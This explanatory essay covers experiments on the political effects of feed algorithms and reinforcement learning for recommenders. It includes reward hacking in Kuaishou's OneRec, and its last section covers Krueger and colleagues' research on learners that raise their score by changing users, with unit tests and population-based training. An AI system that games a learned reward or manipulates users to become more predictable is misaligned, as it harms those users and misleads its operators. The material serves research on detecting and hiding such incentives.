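In summer 2023, users of X could choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to spend about seven weeks on one of the two feeds, assigned at random. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as the effect of switching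 it off.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed moved some opinions in a conservative direction. Of the people who switched, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Ukraine's president was viewed unfavourably by 40.9% of the first group and 33.4% of the second. An index of all the questions on policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Party identification and hostility towards the other party did not change.

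Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these. If switching it off fully reversed the effect of exposure, the index should have fallen by about 0.12. Instead it rose by 0.02 (confidence interval roughly −0.03 to 0.06), which rules out a full reversal in this group.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed showed more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many from news organisations. Among people who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Followed accounts keep appearing in a chronological feed, so someone who switches the algorithm off still sees the accounts it introduced.

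The explanation fits the data, but the two groups also differed in other ways. Participants who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who like to control their own feed may also react differently to losing that control. Only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed, and the researchers had data on followed accounts for fewer than half of them. The political direction of the effect was measured on X in 2023 and may not hold on other platforms or on X today.

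In the best-known experiments on Meta's platforms, which Gauthier and colleagues recount, academics working with the company also removed the algorithm, giving some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. This changed how much political content users saw and made them use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Participants kept the friends, groups and followed accounts they had built up with the algorithm on, so its earlier influence could have persisted. Many commentators nonetheless took the result as evidence that feed algorithms do not affect politics. The result closely matches what happened on X when people switched the algorithm off, and neither experiment measured the effects of the first years of exposure.

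Leaving a platform altogether seems to have a larger effect than removing only its algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers paid people to leave Facebook. This reduced political polarisation in 2018 and reported net votes for Trump in 2020, although the effect on votes did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation predicts this larger effect, because leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm. But leaving also removes everything else on Facebook, so these experiments do not show that the accounts are the cause.

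Interference also limits all of these studies. When a few thousand people switch to a chronological feed, their friends still use the algorithmic one, and politicians and publishers still write posts that do well in it. The experiments measure what happens to one person who switches while everyone else stays. Switching everyone would also change what people post, so its effect could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

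### Twenty minutes on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, avoided the problem of past exposure by building their own video site. It looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. The four experiments had 8,883 participants.

In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose what to watch next from four suggestions, up to a total of five videos. For a random half of participants, two suggestions took the same political side as the last video and two took the opposite side, while for the rest, three took the same side and one took the opposite side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants answered questions about the policy a week before and right after. The fourth experiment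 tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations become steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

The slanted suggestions shifted viewing in the direction of the slant. Conservatives chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than with balanced suggestions, about the difference random clicking would have produced. Liberals chose liberal videos six points more often. People also tended to choose videos from their own side whichever suggestions they got.

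The slanted suggestions hardly changed people's opinions. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most effects were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were both in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who began with a conservative video moved 0.05. For comparison, an effect of 0.04 would mean that 16% of people moved one step on each five-point question.

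The study could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. Moderates got a liberal or a conservative opening video at random, and that choice shifted their opinions by two or three times the smallest detectable effect of the suggestions. A session of this length can therefore change opinions enough for the experiment to detect, but tilting the later suggestions added little.

Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof has now shifted to those who claim that algorithms polarise people. That seems fair for the claim that a few slanted recommendations quickly radicalise the average viewer, but it goes too far for slow change. Suppose each session moved someone by 0.002, a tenth of what the experiment could detect. If the shifts added up, a hundred sessions would move them by 0.2, nearly one step on every question, but the shifts might also fade overnight. An experiment with a single session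 can't distinguish these cases, and Liu and colleagues say that theirs does not address long exposure or small groups of vulnerable people. Most Americans had also heard the arguments about guns and wages many times before, and opinions on a less familiar subject might move more easily.

### Which part of the data moved

The experimental results conflict much less if we separate three distributions: who arrives and in what situation, P(x); what the system shows them, P(a | x); and how they respond to a given item, P(y | x, a). Political attitudes, which the log does not record, matter here as evidence about whether the person changed.

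| Experiment | What the researchers changed | What moved in the data | Survey attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep reminder, 8 days | Ranking of one video | P(a \| x), and P(x) through more night sessions | Not measured |
| Planted news on YouTube, 2 weeks | Recorded history, part of x | P(x), and so the items shown and watched | No detectable change |
| X, algorithm on, 7 weeks | The feed | P(a \| x), and P(x) through followed accounts | Some moved |
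| X, algorithm off, 7 weeks | The feed | P(a \| x); followed accounts stayed | No detectable change |
| Meta, algorithm off, 2020 | The feed | P(a \| x), and P(x) through less use | No detectable change |
| Copy of YouTube, one session | The suggestions | P(a \| x), and so the videos watched | Little change |

Every experiment changed what people saw, and most also changed the circumstances in which the system would next choose for them. None cleanly shows a change in P(y | x, a). The sleep-reminder study comes closest, since people watched a larger share of what the feed offered, but it compares whole categories rather than individual videos. If the system picked better football videos for someone, they would watch a larger share of the football videos it offered even if their response to each video stayed the same.

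Showing both groups the same randomly chosen videos after the treatment would measure this factor directly. A survey works similarly because everyone gets the same question, so a difference in the answers can't come from the feed selecting different material for each group. By that standard, the X experiment is the best evidence among these studies that an algorithm changed people as well as their feeds. The changes were modest and concerned current events more than basic loyalties. Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X that did change hostility between parties, by moving posts expressing it up or down the feed. Which posts an algorithm favours may therefore matter more than whether the feed uses one.

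The other reason for caution is that these experiments were short. The longest followed people for about nine weeks, while many users have had algorithmic feeds for a decade. Effects can also change after a treatment stops. In the sleep-reminder study, at least half of the effect on night use disappeared when the campaign ended, and part of the rest was still there two months later. Nobody could have predicted that pattern from the campaign week alone. Running a test for years would capture slower reactions, but the control group would become less like a platform without the change, because the treatment would have more time to reach it through the shared log and through creators who adapt to the new algorithm.

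## Recommendation as reinforcement learning

An A/B test compares only the policies that engineers think to try. *Reinforcement learning* is a branch of machine learning that searches for the policy with the highest total reward over a sequence of choices, taking into account how each choice affects later ones. Such a policy may get fewer clicks now if that leads to more later.

### States, rewards and the discount factor

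The standard model is a *Markov decision process*. For a recommender, it has five parts:

- The state s is everything about the user and the moment that affects what happens next, such as viewing history, tastes and mood.
- The action a is the item the recommender shows.
- The reward r(s, a) is the expected immediate result, such as a click or minutes watched.
- The transition P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state.
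- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, however the user got there.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) models a music feed with the listener's history as the state and the next track as the action. The reward is 1 for a like, plus up to 0.1 for the share of the track the listener heard. Songs that listeners search for themselves enter their history but do not count as actions, because the recommender did not choose them.

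The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . Matveev and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so a like ten tracks later counts about 35% as much as one now. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10, so the learner in effect plans about ten tracks ahead. One can also read γ as the chance that the user stays for another item.

Let V(s) be the best return that any policy can achieve from state s. The *Bellman equation* splits it into the reward now and the best return afterwards:

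V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The quantity in brackets, usually written Q(s, a), is the long-run value of showing item a to a user in state s.

If γ is 0, the second term vanishes and the recommender picks the item with the best immediate response, as a contextual bandit does. With a larger γ, it also values the state in which each item leaves the user. The recommender's influence on its later data violated the i.i.d. assumption, but here it is modeled by the transition P, which engineers can estimate and use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) also separates problems by whether decisions feed back into the data. Ordinary prediction is enough unless they do, in which case forecasts and decisions depend on each other.

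A recommender may change a reader's state, but the model still assumes that the rules r and P, which describe how readers in each state react, stay the same.

Facebook's Horizon platform, which Rawat describes, checks whether a problem needs reinforcement learning. If nothing in the recorded state helps to predict the next state, the problem is not sequential. If no feature of the state both responds to the action and predicts the reward, a bandit is enough. In the two-item feed, the previous item passes both checks.

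### Solving the two-item feed

The state is the previous item, which is either substantive (S) or clickbait (C). The item the feed shows becomes the next state. The difference d = V(S) − V(C) is the extra value of a reader who has just seen a substantive item rather than a clickbait one.

After clickbait, showing a substantive item instead of more clickbait yields 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 fewer clicks now but γd more later. After a substantive item, the same choice yields 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 fewer clicks now and again γd more later. The best policy therefore depends on how γd compares with 0.1 and 0.2. Because d depends on what the feed shows next, this comparison has to be made separately for each policy.

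Under the **always clickbait** policy, the next item gets 0.7 clicks from a reader in state S and 0.3 from a reader in state C, and after that both readers are in the same state, so d = 0.4. This policy is best if 0.4γ < 0.1, or γ < 1/4.

If the policy always recommends substantive items, the next item gets 0.5 clicks from state S and 0.2 from state C, so d = 0.3. This policy is best if 0.3γ > 0.2, or γ > 2/3.

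Under the alternating policy, V(S) = 0.7 + γV(C) and V(C) = 0.2 + γV(S). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d = V(S) − V(C) = 0.5 − γd, so d = 0.5/(1 + γ). Alternating is best if γd is between 0.1 and 0.2, which means γ is between 1/4 and 2/3.

The only other fixed rule, which repeats whatever came last, is never best, because γd would have to be both above 0.2 and below 0.1.

For a reader who has just seen a substantive item, the expected returns are:

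| γ | Always clickbait | Alternating | Always substantive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.775 | 0.771 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.067 | 1.000 |
| 0.9 | 3.40 | 4.63 | 5.00 |

A discount factor of 2/3 corresponds to an average visit of three items. If visits are shorter than that and nothing carries over to the next visit, some clickbait does get more clicks. If the platform cares about a longer period, a γ below 2/3 will produce the wrong feed, however much data the platform collects. Engineers have to choose γ as part of the objective, because they can't infer from the log how much the future should matter.

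The solution needs only four click rates, which the engineers could already estimate from their first experiment, with clickbait in a random 1% of positions. In contrast, estimating the result of ten clickbait items in a row by weighting whole sequences took weights in the billions, even from a log with 10% clickbait. The four rates are enough because the Markov assumption says that readers remember only the last item, so data on pairs of items can be used to predict the results of longer runs. The same calculation will still give a precise answer if readers remember more, but that answer may be wrong.

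### YouTube's policy gradient

A real platform can't list every state of every user, so it has to approximate. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how YouTube did this for one of the models that select candidate videos for its ranking system. A neural network compressed each user's history into a vector, which served as the state. The policy π then assigned a probability to each of several million videos. Rewards reflected activities such as clicks and watch time, and the return R was their sum over the following 4 to 10 hours.

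The team used an algorithm called REINFORCE, which adjusts the network's parameters in the average direction of

R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that raises the probability of video a in state s. A high return after the video produces a larger step in that direction than a low return does. This method is called a *policy gradient* because it changes the policy directly, without first estimating the value of every video.

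The formula is correct if the current policy produced the data. YouTube's logs came from older versions of the model and from other recommenders, so the team weighted each example by the inverse of its propensity:

[π(a | s) / β(a | s)] · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

where β is the probability with which the mixture of old systems showed the video. The team could not log β, because it didn't control all of those systems and some of them involved no randomness. It trained a second output of the same network to estimate β, and capped the weights at about 20.

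The paper simulates ten items with rewards from 1 to 10 and an old policy that favours the worst ones. Without the weights, the learner ends up showing each item in proportion to its reward times its frequency under the old policy. The best item gets 4.5% of the showings, the same share as the worst, and the average reward is 5.5. With the weights, the learner settles on the best item and the average reward is 10.

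A full correction would need further factors for how often the new policy reaches each state and for every later choice that contributed to the return. Chen and colleagues dropped these factors to limit the noise, so their gradient is slightly biased. It moves the new policy toward the videos that would have been best if the old policy had made all the later choices.

In the two-item feed, this shortcut does little harm. Suppose γ is 0.3, so alternating is best. In a log with 1% clickbait, a reader in state S is worth 0.301 clicks more than one in state C. Multiplied by γ, that is 0.09, just under the 0.1 needed to make a substantive item worth showing after clickbait, so the learner switches to constant clickbait. In the next log, which has 1% substantive items mixed in at random, the difference is 0.399. Multiplied by γ, that is 0.12, so the learner correctly starts to alternate. Retraining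 on clicks alone left the feed stuck on clickbait.

### Choosing several videos at once

YouTube shows a page of videos, and a policy that puts all its probability on the single best one wastes the other places. If the system draws K videos independently and removes duplicates, a video appears on the page with probability

α = 1 − (1 − π)^K

Chen and colleagues trained the model to put good videos anywhere on the page, which multiplies each update by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where K is the number of draws used to fill the page and π is the video's probability of being picked in one draw. With K = 16, a video with π = 1% has a 15% chance of appearing, and its update is multiplied by 13.8. At π = 20%, it has a 97% chance of appearing, and the multiplier falls to 0.56. As a video becomes nearly certain to appear, the updates that raise its probability shrink towards zero, which leaves more probability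 for other videos.

In live tests, this adjustment raised watch time by 0.85%. The team had first tested the basic weighting alone. It had no significant effect on watch time, but people watched 0.53% more videos, and the share of nominations from outside the old system's top ranks almost tripled. Adding exploratory data from 5% of users raised watch time by 0.07%. Loosening the cap on the weights from about 20 to about 150 lowered watch time by 0.52%.

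These gains are real, but they don't establish that planning ahead helped. Both groups in each test used the same reward, and Rawat points out that the team never varied the discount factor to isolate the effect of planning. The tests show the benefit of correcting for what older systems had recommended and of filling a page well. A recommender that optimized only the immediate response could have gained from both.

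*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) deals with pages of several items, or *slates*. Its method, SlateQ, estimates long-run values instead of adjusting the policy directly. This is hard because there are so many possible slates. A simulated test described in *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) had 10 candidates for 3 places, which gives 120 combinations. With 1,000 candidates, there would be 166 million.

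SlateQ assumes that a user picks at most one item, and that the reward and the next state depend only on that pick. The value of a slate A is then

Q(s, A) = Σ P(user picks i | s, A) · Q(s, i)

where Q(s, i) is the long-run value if the user picks item i, and the sum includes the option of picking nothing. Suppose a user picks the first of two videos half the time and the second 30% of the time, and the long-run values are 4 for the first, 10 for the second and 2 for neither. The slate is worth 2 + 3 + 0.4 = 5.4, and the less popular video contributes more. The system needs to learn only one value per item, plus a model of how people choose. The paper acknowledges that items people don't pick can matter too, since a thumbnail may make someone curious about a subject.

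### OneRec and one-step rewards

By 2025, engineers were tuning generative recommenders with methods borrowed from language models. Kuaishou's OneRec is the best-documented case. *OneRec* (2025) reports that in the first live test, a billion-parameter model raised total watch time by 1.21% over the existing system. The gain was 1.68% after engineers also trained the model to prefer videos that a reward model scored highly.

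The later version in the *OneRec Technical Report* generates a group of videos for a user, and a reward model gives each one a score r. Training then makes a video more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

When the reward combined many predicted responses, this tuning increased the time people spent in the main app by 0.26% and in its lighter version, Kuaishou Lite, by 0.22%.

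The engineers call this reinforcement learning, and it uses the same kind of gradient as YouTube's system. But the reward depends only on one video and one user, not on anything that happens afterwards, so γ in the Bellman equation is 0. Matveev and colleagues also criticise such systems for learning to agree with the ranking model instead of maximising long-term reward. If the score were simply the chance of a click, OneRec would show clickbait in the two-item feed.

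Training can also exploit errors in a learned reward, a problem called *reward hacking*. In one OneRec experiment, the model trained on its own latest outputs instead of an earlier version's. The predicted viewing rate rose by 5.6%, but time in the app hardly changed. The engineers attributed the mismatch to slight reward hacking.

Their next system, described in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), learns from real responses instead. It compares how long someone watched a video with how long the same person watched others of similar length. The top quarter of videos on this measure get an advantage of +1, videos that received a "dislike" or similar negative feedback get −1, and training ignores the rest.

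The results depended heavily on which recommender had picked the training videos. When the engineers trained only on videos picked by the older recommender, comments fell by 5.0% and time in the app rose by 0.17%. When they included videos picked by OneRec, with about the same amount of training data, comments rose by 6.4% and time in the app by 0.23%. The reward still covers one video at a time, and the engineers acknowledge that they rely on rules linking short-term responses to long-term value and don't optimise long-term value directly.

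### Stand-ins for long-term value

A one-step reward can still produce a good long-run policy if it includes a penalty for later harm. In the two-item feed, the engineers could subtract a penalty from the reward for every clickbait item. Any penalty above 0.2 clicks makes a myopic learner, which maximizes only the immediate reward, always show substantive items. A clickbait item in a substantive feed reduces clicks on the next item by 0.3, so the penalty doesn't have to match the harm exactly.

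Much of current practice consists of finding such adjustments. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a system at the image-sharing company Pinterest that predicts whether people will return to images they saved. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), also from Pinterest, tests rewards based on later activity. It tracks "successful sessions", which correlate positively with weekly use and the number of days people are active. The correlation is weak support for using them as a target, because keen users would have more successful sessions and more active days even if neither caused the other.

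Other systems are trained to optimise over a longer horizon. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a ranking policy that maximises value over a session on a video streaming platform. In a live test on 40 million users, the policy produced 8.85% more watch events and 3.69% more saved videos than a one-step greedy policy. Of the live tests here, this one comes closest to comparing planning with γ = 0. But it measures what people did on the platform, and watching more does not necessarily mean that they were better off.

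*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the whole relationship between a viewer and a creator. On Kuaishou's video feed in late 2024, the method raised daily use by 0.083% and weekly retention by 0.021%. According to the paper, a gain of 0.02% reflects millions of additional active users, but 0.021% of 400 million users is about 84,000.

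*SWIM* (2026) scores about 70 complete lists of videos on Kuaishou and picks the best one. It uses whole sessions as the training signal. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports a test at Kwai, Kuaishou's app in Brazil, where generative retrieval now supplies 57% of what people see. The test added separate parts to the model for watch time, sharing and new videos, but did not evaluate reinforcement learning.

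| Live test | Length | Time in app | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OneRec Technical Report*, main app / Lite | 1 week | +0.54% / +1.24% | +0.05% / +0.08% |
| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, main app / Lite | 1 week | +0.47% / +0.74% | +0.07% / +0.03% |
| *SWIM* | 1 week | +0.35% | +0.05% |
| *Multi-Decoder OneRec* | 1 week | +0.37% | +0.19% |
| *Save, Revisit, Retain* | 2 months | +0.39% | +0.01%, not significant |

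The baselines and retention measures differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the systems. The first OneRec row compares the whole system with Kuaishou's older one, and the second compares OneRec-V2 with its predecessor. For Kuaishou, retention means how active users remain over seven days. For Kwai, it is the number of users retained after seven days, and for Pinterest, it is the number who spent any time in the app.

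Kuaishou's users spend more than two hours a day in the app, so SWIM's gain of 0.35% is about 25 seconds a day per user. The gains at Kwai are similar or larger, so a rise in retention does not by itself show that a system has learned to plan. A week-long test also can't show whether people still use the app after a year. In the longest of these tests, people spent more time in the app, but the number of people using it did not rise significantly.

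Gains for current viewers can also harm others. When the engineers had OneRec-V2 handle every request from a separate 1% of users, comments rose by 29% on the main app, but views of newly uploaded videos fell by 45% there and by 37% on Kuaishou Lite. The engineers call this drop a critical challenge. If new creators can't find an audience, some will stop uploading. A Markov decision process for one viewer doesn't capture this effect, because its state describes the viewer and not the supply of videos.

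### Hidden states and distant rewards

No platform observes a user's full state. It can record that someone skipped three videos, but not whether they were bored, tired or getting off the bus. Engineers use the recorded history instead, usually compressed by a neural network, and hope that it captures the relevant parts of that state.

Some methods cope better than others when the log omits part of the state. Suppose the log of the two-item feed does not include the previous item. A learner that applies the Bellman equation to this log has only one state, so it predicts the same future clicks after either item and picks clickbait for every γ. A learner that adds up the clicks that actually followed each item does better, because that total includes the harm from clickbait even though the log does not record its cause. With 1% clickbait in the log and γ = 0.9, this learner finds that a clickbait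 item gains 0.20 clicks immediately but loses 0.27 on the next item, so it picks the substantive one.

Long delays make this much harder. Someone who watches 400 videos a day sees 2,800 in a week, and all 2,800 share the credit for a single outcome, whether that person opens the app on the eighth day. A discount factor of 0.9 per video gives tomorrow's rewards, 400 videos away, a weight of less than a billionth of a billionth. For a reward a week away to count half as much as one now, the discount factor would have to be 0.99975, and the return would then include the noise of thousands of other responses. YouTube's return stopped after 4 to 10 hours, so it could not reflect whether anyone came back the next week.

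### Simulated users

In games, a learner can play millions of rounds against itself, but a recommender would need simulated people to practise this way. Chen and colleagues judged users' behaviour too complex to simulate realistically, so YouTube could learn how someone would respond to an unfamiliar video only by showing it to a real person.

Matveev and colleagues train a model of listeners on a public music dataset. They combine it with sequence weights to estimate how much reward a new policy would earn, and the recommender uses it to simulate several possible continuations before choosing a track. Their policy had higher estimated rewards per session than models trained to predict the next track, and using more computation for simulation increased the predicted reward further. But that last gain is predicted by the listener model, so it may partly reflect cases where the model overestimates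 the reward from real listeners.

A simulator's assumptions can determine which policy looks best. If simulated readers of the two-item feed have no memory, they click on 70% of clickbait items however many they have seen, and recommending clickbait is better for every γ. If they remember one item, recommending substantive items is better when γ is above 2/3. Small errors also build up over long simulations. If a simulator has a 1% chance of error at each step, only 37% of its 100-step sequences will be free of errors.

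### Pessimism about states the log never reached

Most recommenders learn from stored logs, an approach called *offline reinforcement learning*. A new policy may lead users into states that the old one never produced, so the log has no data on how they respond there.

Suppose the engineers had prevented the two-item feed from ever showing two clickbait items in a row. The log would then lack one of the four click rates, and the learner would have to estimate the rate for clickbait after clickbait. If it estimates 0.7, the rate for clickbait after a substantive item, constant clickbait seems to be worth 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7 clicks at γ = 0.9, compared with 5 for substantive items. The platform switches to clickbait and gets a return of 3.4. The Bellman equation makes such mistakes more likely because it takes the maximum over actions, which favors overestimated values.

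*Pessimism* means assuming that choices with little data are bad until data show otherwise. If the learner assumes a click rate of 0 for clickbait after clickbait, it correctly chooses the substantive feed at γ = 0.9. Once it has some data, it can use the low end of the plausible range. For 30 clicks in 100 views, Hoeffding's bound gives a range of about 16% to 44%, so the learner would use 16%. But a pessimistic learner misses good options that nobody has tried. If readers had clicked on 70% of repeated clickbait, the platform would have lost two out of every seven clicks by being pessimistic.

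A common method called conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the loss when it estimates values:

λ · average of [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, logged action) ]

The first term is large when any action has a very high estimated value, and the second reduces the penalty for actions in the log. Together they lower high estimates that the data don't support. Rawat reports that engineers at Meta used this method to tune automatic bidding for advertisers. They trained it on a log of about 200,000 campaigns in which they had varied the bids slightly at random. In their simulator, training was unstable with little or no penalty, and a penalty weight of 1 produced almost no improvement. A weight of 0.1 worked, and in two live tests it improved the platform's performance measure by 0.17% and 0.16%.

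Chapagain bounds the value lost by penalizing large weights in a simpler setting, where each visit is a separate choice between two-stage recommenders. If λ times each policy's average squared weight is subtracted from its estimated value, then with unlimited data the chosen policy is worse than the best one by at most λ times the best policy's average squared weight. If λ is 0.01 and the best policy's average squared weight is 2, the loss is at most 0.02. If the average is 100, the loss could be as large as 1, but the log also provides the least support for estimating that policy's value.

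### Old policies and changed users

People often use "distribution shift" for two problems that arise when engineers deploy a policy trained on logged data. One is the mismatch between the old policy, which produced that data, and the new one. The other is that users change in response to what they see.

The mismatch can occur even if users don't change. If each visitor to a news site comes only once, earlier recommendations can't affect them. A new policy may still favour articles that the old one rarely showed, so the log will contain little evidence about those articles. Propensity weights, pessimism and fresh data all address this. In live tests at Facebook, a new notification policy initially performed about as well as the old one, then improved as it was retrained on data it had produced.

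Users can also change when there is no mismatch between the old and new policies. When retraining left the two-item feed stuck on 99% clickbait, the two policies were the same, so every weight was 1, but readers were still less willing to click than they would have been after substantive items. Training OneRec-V2 on its own videos likewise reduced the mismatch, but it didn't reward the model for accounting for how today's feed affects tomorrow's viewer. That requires either a reward that reflects later effects, or both a state that records the change in the user and a γ above 0.

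The problems become hard to separate when a policy moves users into new states. In the original log of the two-item feed, readers had just seen clickbait 1% of the time, but under a policy that always shows clickbait, they nearly always have. The new feed puts readers in a state that the old feed rarely produced, so the log contains little data on them. Weights for single choices, like YouTube's, do not correct for this. Retraining on data collected after deployment can fill the gap, but by then readers have already been shown the new feed.

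## When a learner gains by changing its users

In the two-item feed, the learner dropped clickbait when it planned ahead to get more clicks. But if the engineers scored the system on how accurately it predicts clicks, showing only clickbait would score better, because disappointed readers' clicks are easier to predict.

The argument that training could produce a system that raises its score this way has five premises:

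1. The score does not distinguish better predictions from more predictable users.
2. Some users, or some moods of the same user, are easier to predict than others.
3. What the system shows affects which users and moods it meets later.
4. Training favours behaviour partly for its later effects on the score.
5. The system has enough capacity and data to find behaviour with these effects.

The first premise holds for any ordinary measure of accuracy, and the second is almost certainly true. Experiments on real platforms partly support the third. Most of the disagreement is about the last two.

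### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the measured performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. Premises 1 to 3 make the incentive present, premise 4 reveals it, and premise 5 allows the learner to pursue it.

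Engineers routinely hide incentives from models. For example, they keep test data out of training because a model would score better on its final test if it memorised the answers.

Making a learner myopic can hide the incentive to change users. Suppose an inflammatory article drives away moderate readers, who are hard to predict. The system's accuracy improves on later visits, but a myopic learner's training gives the article no credit for the improvement.

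Hiding an incentive does not prevent the behaviour, so the system may still drive readers away by accident. It also gives the system no incentive to keep people as they are, which Krueger and colleagues often consider an advantage because good arguments also change people's minds. They worry that engineers may not realise what is hiding the incentive and may reveal it with a seemingly harmless change to the training method.

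### Two unit tests

The researchers built two tests to find out which methods reveal the incentive. The tests are so simple that any learner with a revealed incentive should pursue it.

In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers in each round, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers have a mean of zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. The second number has a variance of 1. The first number has a variance of σ², unless the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first number is exactly 0.

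Suppose σ² is 1. Predicting 0 for both numbers gives an average total loss of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. Predicting 0 for the first and just over 0.5 for the second gives about 0 + 1.25 = 1.25. The learner can therefore reduce its total loss by making a worse second prediction that makes the next round easier, and it fails the test if it does so.

Ordinary training passes the test because each update moves the second prediction towards the number that just came up, which keeps the prediction near 0. The only benefit of a higher prediction is a lower loss on the first number in the next round, and the update does not link that loss to the earlier prediction.

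The second test is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here a single agent plays against its own previous move, which it can't observe. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting increases the current reward by ½ but reduces the next round's reward by 1. Cooperating is better in the long run if the discount factor γ is above ½. The researchers set γ to 0, so the agent should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates. An agent trained with REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method that YouTube used, passes.

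The two-item feed has a similar structure, with clickbait as the defecting move. An agent that "failed" the test in this feed would show substantive articles and get the platform more clicks. The test detects whether a learner responds to its own later effects, but not whether those effects are harmful.

### Adding an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues warned in 2019 that *meta-learning*, in which one learning process adjusts another, could create an incentive to cause distribution shift. They tested this with *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it ranks the learners by performance, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The individual learners form the inner loop, and the selection among them forms the outer loop.

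Each learner was still myopic, but with the outer loop many failed both tests. Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate. Shorter intervals also increased failures because the outer loop had more chances to copy such a learner.

The outer loop judged learners only on the last round of each interval, and some failed even when the interval was a single round. A longer evaluation period therefore doesn't explain why the outer loop revealed the incentive.

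An example with five learners shows how this can happen. At first, all of them cooperate and get 0. Then one defects and gets ½, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. In the next round, the original defector gets −½ because it also defected in the previous round, while the copy gets ½. A round later, both defectors get −½ and the three cooperators still get 0, so the outer loop starts to replace defectors with cooperators. A learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so even one round's reward reflects its earlier choices.

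To test the two explanations separately, the researchers first replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the interval. Agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one round, so a longer time horizon can also reveal the incentive.

Second, they removed the outer loop and used a form of Q-learning with γ = 0, which records the average reward for each move. If the learner's previous move were cooperation as often as defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But a learner that usually repeats its previous move mostly gets 0 for cooperating and −½ for defecting, so its recorded average for cooperation can be as high as for defection. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time.

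That result is fragile. Only ten runs failed in a larger set of 30 that included those five. The researchers also had to start each learner as if it had just cooperated and give it one invented memory of defecting after a defection. Without these conditions, Q-learning always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. After a learner cooperates, it moves to another copy, and the next learner in the old copy gets the benefit. This reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in populations of ten with one-round intervals. No Q-learner cooperated most of the time under context swapping.

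Replication has been limited. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote code to replicate parts of the second test. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a proposal by one of the paper's co-authors, suggests training a language model on the game with a myopic reward. It reports no results and warns that any results could be hard to interpret, because a model might imitate far-sighted behaviour in its training text or recognise the test.

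### A simulated news site

To see whether the same thing could happen in recommendation, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on an article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the clicks.

Two rules change the users. If w is a user type's interest in the top article, then

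loyalty ← loyalty + 0.03w

w ← w + 0.003

Loyal user types visit more often. After each step, the simulation rescales the user type's interests, so greater interest in one kind of article reduces interest in the others.

The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. Each trial used 20 recommenders, and where population-based training was used, its outer loop selected the most accurate every ten steps. With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the mix of users and their interests both changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of user left.

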